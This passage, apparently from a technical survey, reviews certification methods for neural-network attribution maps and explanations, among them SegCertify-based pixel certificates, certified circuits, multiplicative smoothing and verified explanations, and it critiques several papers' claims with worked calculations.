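An overlap certificate might guarantee that 60 of the top 100 pixels will stay in the top 100, but it doesn't identify which 60, which a doctor reading the map would want to know. Anani, Lorenz, Fritz and Schiele (2025) certify each pixel separately in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They turn the map into a segmentation with two classes, "important" and "unimportant", and apply SegCertify, the algorithm that Fischer and colleagues developed for street scenes.

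### Important, unimportant or undecided

The method works with any way of computing attributions, because it uses only the finished maps. Like Sparsified SmoothGrad, it assigns a 1 to the top K% of pixels in each noisy map and a 0 to the rest. SegCertify then certifies a pixel as important if its probability of getting a 1 is above the threshold τ, and as unimportant if its probability of getting a 0 is above τ. All other pixels stay undecided.

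The default settings are 100 noisy copies, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give every certified pixel a radius of 0.10. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and with the Bonferroni correction for that many tests, at least 96 of the 100 copies have to agree on a pixel to certify it (this calculation is not in the paper). A pixel that is in the top K% in 99 copies is certified as important, and one that is there in 3 copies is certified as unimportant. A pixel that is there in 85 copies stays undecided, although its true probability of being in the top K% is probably above 0.75.

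The guarantee holds for all certified pixels at once, with 99.9% confidence. After any input change of length up to 0.10, a pixel certified as important will still be in the top K% in more than half of the noisy maps. The guarantee therefore applies to a smoothed binary map, in which each pixel takes its majority value across the noisy maps. It doesn't cover the scores or the attribution method's map of the clean image. That map could rank a pixel first even if the pixel is certified as unimportant.

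The paper repeats SegCertify's theorem, including the slip described earlier, so an attacker may be able to turn certified pixels into undecided ones. Only pixels whose probability starts above 0.91 are sure to stay above 0.75. The share of certified pixels and the certified localization score can therefore both change within the radius, though the paper describes them as constant there.

### Twelve methods on five networks

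The experiments cover 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classify all 100 test images with high confidence.

Five of the methods work backwards from the class score. They include the input gradient, integrated gradients and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which distributes the score back through the network one layer at a time by fixed rules. Another five, including Grad-CAM, combine the network's internal feature maps. The remaining two alter the image and measure the resulting score. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, while RISE hides random parts of it thousands of times and rates each pixel by the scores of the versions in which it stayed visible.

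When the methods score the input pixels directly, RISE certifies the most pixels and LRP comes second. The input gradient, integrated gradients and the two other gradient-based methods certify almost none. SegCertify uses neither a triangle inequality nor a limit on gradient length, so neither can explain this result. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel stays undecided because too many of the noisy maps disagree about it. For gradient maps at this noise level, much of the looseness seen in earlier certificates therefore comes from the maps themselves.

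RISE is stable partly because it is coarse. Its masks start as grids of 6 by 6 cells, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores, and each map averages 6,000 masks. Computing maps for 100 noisy copies of a single image therefore takes 600,000 runs of the network.

The methods can also score positions in the network's last spatial layer instead of the input pixels. For ResNet-18 this gives a 7 by 7 map of scores, which software then stretches to the size of the image. Nearly all the methods certify more pixels this way. But Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that such a map explains only the last step of the computation, a much easier task. When they compared methods at the same layer, some of the apparent differences in quality essentially vanished.

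The paper also tests whether the certified pixels are in the right place. It joins four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and computes the map for one of the classes. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in that class's quarter, so a map that spreads importance evenly would score 25%. With K = 10%, LRP, RISE and Occlusion put nearly all of these pixels in the correct quarter. In a third test, which blacks out the certified pixels in order of importance, LRP and RISE at the input layer cause the steepest drop in the network's confidence.

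The paper concludes that LRP and RISE offer the best overall balance. The conclusion about LRP is based on four of the five networks, because the paper did not adapt LRP to the transformer, and on one choice of propagation rules. Rao and colleagues, who used the same rules in their main tests, found that LRP's localization depends heavily on the choice of rules, and that two networks computing the same function can get different LRP maps.

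Their results for RISE were much worse. It localized poorly at every layer they tried, because pixels outside the correct quarter share masks with pixels inside it and get the same credit. They used different networks, 1,000 masks instead of 6,000, and a score that counted all positive attributions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. The discrepancy suggests that the ranking depends on the configuration.

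The grid test also has a weakness that certification can't fix. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, in which features of one dog raise the score for the other breed. A map that highlights both dogs then reflects the network correctly but loses points.

Blurring attribution maps before certifying them seems worth testing. It takes little compute, and none of the 12 certified methods includes it. Rao and colleagues blurred integrated-gradient maps with a wide Gaussian filter, and on the network VGG19 the blurred maps at the input layer localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring averages the scores of neighbouring pixels, so it should also make their ranks steadier under noise.

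### Perfect certificates for constant maps

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, have the highest certification rates at the last layer of the convolutional networks. But their certified pixels fall in the correct quarter of the grid no more often than chance. The paper attributes this to their maps being almost constant.

For a ResNet, a short calculation shows why. After the last spatial layer, the network averages each feature map A_k over its M positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so the class score is

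$$S=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M}A_k(p),\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(p)}=\frac{w_k}{M}.$$

The derivative is the same at every position p and for every image, so neither noise nor an attacker can change it. Guided backpropagation gives the same result because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, and there are none after this layer.

The paper's explanation is max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small block. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) gives that explanation for VGG-11, where max pooling follows the last layer and sends the whole gradient to the largest activation. ResNets use an average there, so the explanation doesn't apply to them.

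When all scores are tied, the ranking depends on how the software breaks ties. In the grids in the paper's appendix, every pixel of these constant maps is certified as unimportant at K = 50%. This contradicts the paper's definition, under which every noisy map gives a 1 to half of the pixels. The average probability of a 1 is then 0.5, so the probabilities can't all be below 0.25. Presumably the code marks only scores above a cutoff, and no score in a constant map is above it.

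The deletion test doesn't reveal the problem with these maps either. Removing the pixels they mark as important makes the network's confidence drop sharply, which would normally suggest that a map is faithful. According to the paper, this happens because the marked pixels form a regular grid, and blacking out such a grid disrupts the prediction wherever the object is.

### What the certification rate counts

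The certification rate includes pixels certified as unimportant, so a map with no important pixels can have a rate of 100%. Constant maps are an extreme case of this problem.

For small K, even random scores can get a high certification rate. If an attribution method ignored the image and drew new random scores every time, each pixel would miss the top set with probability 0.9 at K = 10%, which is above the threshold of 0.75. With 100 noisy copies, only about 2% of the pixels would be certified as unimportant, but with 1,000 copies practically all of them would be. At K = 5%, about 44% would be certified with just 100 copies. The certificates would be valid because the smoothed map is stable, but the map would mark no pixels as important.

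A better measure is the number of pixels certified as important, divided by the number in the top K%. For random scores this would be close to zero. The paper's charts show pixels certified as important and pixels certified as unimportant in different shades, and as K falls, most of the certified pixels are unimportant. But even this measure wouldn't detect a pattern that is the same for every image, so the localization test is still necessary.

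The localization score also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on K and on how many pixels stay undecided. The correct quarter of a grid holds 25% of its pixels. If K is 50% and every top pixel is certified, at most half of the top pixels can fit in that quarter, so the maximum score is 50%. At K = 10% the maximum is 100%, so some of the improvement at small K only reflects this higher limit. A method that certifies only a handful of pixels can score 100% at any K. This may be why the plain gradient has the highest localization score on ResNet-18 at the input layer, where it certifies almost nothing.

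### How small a radius of 0.10 is

The paper doesn't state the scale of its pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image moves each value by about 0.07 of a brightness level. A standard image file couldn't store this change, because rounding would remove it. By concentrating the change, an attacker could move a single value by 26 levels, or about 650 values by one level each. If the noise was added after the normalization that ImageNet networks usually apply, which divides the values by roughly 0.225, all of these changes are more than four times smaller.

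The radius is about three times the 0.03 that Levine and colleagues certified, but the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues has a length of about 12, which is still 120 times larger. The paper also tries radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require more noise, and most methods certify fewer pixels at these radii.

A higher τ would also increase the radius. With τ = 0.95 it would be 0.25, but no method certified any pixels at that setting because, as with segmentations, 100 copies are too few. If a pixel's true probability were exactly 0.95, all 100 copies would agree on it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The permitted error is 0.001, so even unanimous agreement is not strong enough evidence, and a perfectly constant map would fail too. One pixel tested on its own would need 135 copies, and an image with 50,176 pixels would need 346 after correcting for multiple tests. With 100 copies and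 that correction, τ can't exceed about 0.84, which limits the radius to just under σ. A few hundred more copies are practical for most methods, but RISE would then need about two million runs of the network per image.

### Certified circuits

The same approach can certify explanations that refer to a network's internal components. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's neurons or connections that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. To find one, researchers collect examples of the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, score every component on them and keep the highest-scoring components. The resulting circuit can depend on which examples they chose.

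In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat each component as a pixel that is either in or out of the circuit. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, instead of adding noise to the input, then run the circuit-finding algorithm on the remaining examples. After 1,000 repetitions, SegCertify certifies each component as in or out, or leaves it undecided. The certified circuit consists of the components certified as in.

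The radius is a number of edits r to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The argument behind it, which comes from an earlier method called RS-Del, is simple. With probability at least p^r, the random deletions remove every example that the edits touched, and what remains looks the same as before. So r edits can lower a component's probability of inclusion by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

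$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 images.

They repeat SegCertify's mistake by stating that the certified circuit stays exactly the same after any such edit. Suppose a neuron enters the circuit unless one particular mislabelled photograph is in the sample. If the dataset lacks that photograph, the neuron is in every sampled circuit. Adding the photograph is a single edit, but the neuron is then in only 60% of them, below the 95% threshold, so it becomes undecided and drops out of the certified circuit.

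The measured results are still strong. The table compares ordinary and certified circuits, each at the size where its accuracy peaks. The image tests use ResNet-101, and the text tasks use GPT-2 Small, an early language model. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses and surroundings. In the two text tasks, the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

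| Test data | Accuracy: full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Parts kept: ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Names | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Names, harder, with distracting clauses | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

The strict threshold seems to explain much of the gain. When Anani and colleagues kept every neuron that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 sampled circuits, accuracy rose less. The neurons that the 95% threshold removes tend to respond to things that merely appear with the object, such as the wrist under a digital watch. The certified circuits also barely depend on the random deletions. Over 40 repetitions, the circuits for the same class had an average intersection over union of 0.97.

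The accuracy figures for images overstate how well the circuits perform, though. Anani and colleagues test the crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, so a pruned network that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Accuracy rises from 7% for the full network to 94% for the circuit, which suggests that pruning removes much of the evidence for competing classes. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the gain this explains. The ImageNet row also reports accuracy on the same 50 images per class used to find the circuit.

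For GPT-2, Anani and colleagues report guarantees against as many as 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The largest radii come from deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, as they do in two of their three text tasks. The average sample then contains a single prompt, and 37% of the samples contain none. The paper doesn't specify which circuit an empty sample gives, and none of the options is good:

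- If an empty sample gives an empty circuit, no component can appear in more than 63% of the circuits. The threshold is at least 85%, so no component could be certified as in.
- If the algorithm redraws empty samples, the formula for r no longer applies. An attacker who replaces 59 of the 100 prompts with unrelated ones would control most of the samples that contain one prompt.
- If an empty sample gives some default circuit, only components of that default can reach the threshold.

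Few samples are empty when there are more examples or fewer deletions. In the simpler of the two tasks with names, the deletion probability is 0.95, which leaves under 1% of the samples empty and gives a radius of 8 or 9 edits. For images, Anani and colleagues also tried sets of 1,000 per class. Deleting 99% of the images then leaves about ten per sample, and almost no samples are empty. The certified circuits still beat the ordinary ones on all five image collections at a radius of 59 edits.

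## Guaranteeing what an explanation says about the prediction

The certificates in the previous sections compare one map with another. A doctor looking at a highlighted region may instead want to know whether that region really accounts for the diagnosis. Several newer guarantees address this question. Most start with a set of features, often the highest-scored ones, and guarantee something about how the model behaves when other features change.

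### Revealing more of the image

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) describes a network that labels a photograph "goldfish". The network keeps this label, with 96% confidence, when all but the highest-scored quarter of the image is set to zero. But restoring one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changes the label to "axolotl".

Xue and colleagues want to rule this out. They call a selection of features *incrementally stable* with radius r if revealing any r or fewer of the hidden features leaves the label unchanged. Checking every case is impractical, because if a map selects 16 of 64 patches, there are 6.5 billion ways to reveal 10 of the other 48.

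*Multiplicative smoothing* makes a proof possible. It keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the class probabilities over many such random masks. The proof is short:

1. Reveal r extra features. A randomly masked copy of the image changes only if the mask keeps at least one of them.
2. The probability of that is at most rλ.
3. Each class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its average changes by at most rλ.
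4. The leading class can lose rλ and the runner-up can gain rλ. The label is therefore safe as long as 2rλ is smaller than the gap between them.

If p_A and p_B are the two highest average probabilities when only the selected features are visible, the radius is

$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, r is 2.8, so the user can reveal any two of the 48 hidden patches. Even complete confidence would give a radius of only 4. A smaller λ raises this limit but gives the classifier fewer patches. At λ = 1/8, it receives an average of only two of the 16 selected patches at a time. Raising the limit to 10 would require λ = 1/20, and the average would fall below one patch.

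The bound is loose because it assumes that a single new patch could completely reverse the prediction in every copy where it is visible. Replacing rλ with the exact probability for independent masks would only raise the limit at λ = 1/8 from 4 patches to 5.

Unlike the Gaussian certificates, this one can avoid sampling error. Step 2 doesn't require features to be masked independently, so Xue and colleagues use just 64 masks, in which every feature appears with the right frequency, and run the network on all of them. Adding Gaussian noise to the mask would not work because it would partly reveal features that are supposed to be hidden.

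They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet images, after retraining the networks on masked inputs. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most for a ResNet-50. When they attacked 250 images, the label often stayed the same even with as many as half of the patches changed, and they conclude that the certificates are "quite conservative". The attack used only the network's outputs, so a stronger one might narrow the gap between certified and observed robustness.

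They also certify the reverse operation, in which the user starts from the full image and hides up to r unselected features. The radius r depends only on the class probabilities for the full image, so it is the same for every map and can't help anyone choose between them.

The guarantee covers the smoothed model's label when hidden features are revealed at their true values. It doesn't cover attacks that change pixel values. It also doesn't identify which selected features matter, since an explanation that selects the whole image would be perfectly stable.

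### Counting how often the label survives

Jin and colleagues, including Xue and Wong, later judged these radii too small to be useful. The proof relies on a limit on the model's sensitivity that holds for every possible mask, but the user needs a guarantee only near one selection. At λ = 1/4, a common setting in the earlier experiments, the radius cannot exceed 2 patches, while Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196. The certificates also barely distinguished between attribution methods.

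They replace the yes-or-no property with a *stability rate*, the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the label unchanged. The certifier estimates this rate without smoothing, by drawing additions at random and counting how many preserve the label. With 150 draws, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

This gives informative results for the original model even when r is large. On images, selections from LIME and SHAP, which score features by altering the input, had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods. All of these methods had higher rates than random selection. The differences were less clear on a language model.

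For very large r, the rate is less demanding than it sounds. A map that selects a quarter of the 196 patches leaves 147 hidden. A random addition of up to 100 of these usually contains about 74, because most sets of hidden patches are close to that size, so raising r beyond about 90 hardly changes the rate.

The more serious weakness is that random additions are much less likely to change the label than additions an opponent chooses. Suppose revealing one particular hidden patch always changes the label. A random addition of up to three patches includes that patch 2% of the time, so the stability rate is 98%, but an opponent can change the label by revealing just that patch.

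Jin and colleagues also offer a "hard" certificate, which applies when every sampled addition preserves the label. If 150 draws all do so, then with 90% confidence at most 1.5% of the possible additions change the label. For additions of up to three patches, 1.5% is still about 8,000 sets. They acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

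Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate in their tests. They also prove that smoothing shrinks an upper bound on the share of harmful additions by a factor of λ. But the proof assumes the model's margin of confidence stays fixed, and smoothing can reduce that margin too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Features that provably settle the label

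A *verified explanation* is a set of features with a worst-case guarantee for the original model. If those features keep their exact values, changing any or all of the other features by up to ε each cannot alter the label.

To find such an explanation, an algorithm goes through the features in some order and tries letting each one vary. A *verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network for a whole range of inputs, checks whether the label is still certain. If it is, the feature stays free to vary. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the feature to the explanation.

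Suppose a model's score is 3a + 2b + c, and an input scores 0.35 above the threshold for its label. If each feature can vary by up to 0.1, letting a vary can lower the score by up to 0.3, letting b vary by up to 0.2, and letting c vary by up to 0.1.

- Starting with c and b uses up 0.3 of the margin. There is no room to free a, so the explanation is {a}.
- Starting with a also uses up 0.3. Now neither b nor c can be freed, and the explanation is {b, c}.

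Both explanations are correct, and neither contains a superfluous feature. In this example, either a or b can be safely freed alone, but not both at once, so features have to be checked together.

The main obstacle is computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report the following averages for the 784-pixel MNIST digits:

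| ReLU units | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The largest network has about 17 million parameters. Its average comes from only three images, and it was trained to be easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues still call such networks small compared with those in real applications.

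On the two larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it proves that a pixel is safe to free or finds a change that alters the label. When this happens, the usual algorithm adds the pixel to the explanation and fixes its value. On the largest network, the algorithm took four hours per digit and put 452 pixels in the explanation, but found no change that altered the label.

De Palma and colleagues instead mark the pixel as unknown and let it keep varying in later checks. This makes harmful changes easier to find. Of the 457 pixels in the last row, 207 had an example of a changed label and 249 were unknown. The 207 may not all be indispensable, because the examples may also rely on changes to unknown pixels. In the paper's nine-feature illustration, the group with harmful examples includes one feature that the usual algorithm proves safe to free.

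*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. Its verifier computes a linear bound on the network's output, which gives the most that freeing each feature could reduce the margin over a rival class, as in the score above. The algorithm frees the features with the smallest possible reductions, as long as their total stays within the margin over every rival class, then recomputes the bound and repeats. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image and left 322 features fixed. The previous leading method took 185 seconds and left 338. The bound overstates the reductions, so some of the fixed features might be safe to free, but a slower, exact check freed none of them for this network. These results are for ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels.

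Verified explanations can cover large changes. In the last row of the table, an attacker may change 327 free pixels by up to 0.25 each, for a total l2 length of up to 4.5, which is far beyond the radii of the smoothing certificates for maps. If the free features change by up to δ, the same explanation still determines the label at the new input, but only for further changes of up to ε − δ. The algorithm might return a different set there, but the old one remains correct.

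The guarantee does not apply if a fixed feature changes, even slightly. The size of the set also depends heavily on ε. If the network withstands changes of ε in every pixel, the empty set is a valid explanation, because nothing needs to stay fixed. If ε is large enough, the set may include nearly the whole image. A set of 457 out of 784 pixels gives a reader little idea of where to look.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, narrow the question to one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60. They rank the pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake, then find the longest run from the top of the ranking that can vary by ε without the network preferring the dangerous label. Binary search does this in about 10 calls to the verifier for 784 pixels. The highlighted pixels are the ones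 that may change, the opposite of the usual verified explanation. The proof doesn't rule out a switch to some third label.

### How far one explanation applies

Some explanations are themselves small models, such as a linear formula that approximates the network near one input. We can ask how far from that input the formula stays accurate. If the network computes x², the tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1, and its error is (x − 1)². A user who tolerates an error of 0.04 can rely on the tangent between 0.8 and 1.2.

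In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) search for the largest such region in many dimensions. The region is a box around the input. Their method, which needs only the model's outputs, samples points in a box, enlarges the box if the explanation is accurate enough at all of them, and shrinks it otherwise. The most refined version concentrates its samples where the accuracy has been lowest.

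The chance that sampling misses a failure depends on how much of the box the failure occupies. If the explanation is clearly wrong in 1% of the box, 1,000 uniform samples will all miss the failure with probability about 0.00005. But if it is wrong only in a corner that covers half the range of each of 20 features, that corner is about a millionth of the box, and 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. Adaptive sampling can help if accuracy declines gradually towards the corner, but not if it drops suddenly. The certifier also has to estimate the unknown size of the failing region.

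When the search succeeds, the user knows that the explanation describes the original model throughout a region and can reuse it for other inputs in that region. A map that only ranks pixels makes no numerical prediction, so it has no such region unless someone turns it into a formula.

### Guarantees for typical inputs

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes *conformal* methods, which use measurements on past inputs to set a limit on the same measurement for the next input. Suppose a certifier measures how much the maps for 99 inputs each change under small random perturbations. If the next input comes from the same source, its value will be at most the 95th smallest of the 99 with at least 95% probability. The same procedure can give a lower limit on *faithfulness*, meaning how well a map reflects what the model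 computed.

The only major assumption is that new inputs resemble the old ones, or differ from them in a limited and known way. An attacker who designs an input violates this assumption. The 95% is also an average over inputs, so the limit may fail consistently for one unusual group of patients. Most of the experiments measure how a model's average attributions shift when it has less training data, which is broader than measuring single maps.

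The paper's main theorem concerns checks on predictions, such as accuracy and calibration. If two models differ only in the weight they give to a feature that is zero in all the test data, every such check gives identical results for both. Their explanations still differ, and so do their predictions once the feature is nonzero. In a simulation, making the feature nonzero lowered one model's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.41.

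Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a flaw requires access to the model's internals, and they include certified robustness among the checks that would miss it. This conclusion is too strong, because randomized smoothing adds noise to every feature, including the inactive one, and a verifier also lets that feature vary. Both therefore evaluate the models at inputs where the models differ. Querying a model on inputs outside the test data could also reveal the flaw.

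### Is this the question users have?

One objection to all of these guarantees is that they address a different problem from the one users raised. Users worried that a tiny change to a slide could rearrange the map, and of these methods, only the conformal limits bound how much the map can move. Even the pixel-level certificates, though loose, identify pixels that will stay in the top set.

The reply is that similarity was only a substitute for what users want to know. Even a constant map achieves similarity, and a map can change completely and still be correct. In the example with three features, {a} and {b, c} share no features, so switching from one to the other would fail every similarity test, although each set is enough to determine the label.

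The reply is convincing for someone who wants to know whether the highlighted evidence is enough for the prediction, such as an auditor checking that a label doesn't depend on a photograph's background. It is less convincing for a doctor who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy. If either of two regions of a slide would be enough for the diagnosis, a proof about one of them is true, but the doctor also needs to know about the other.
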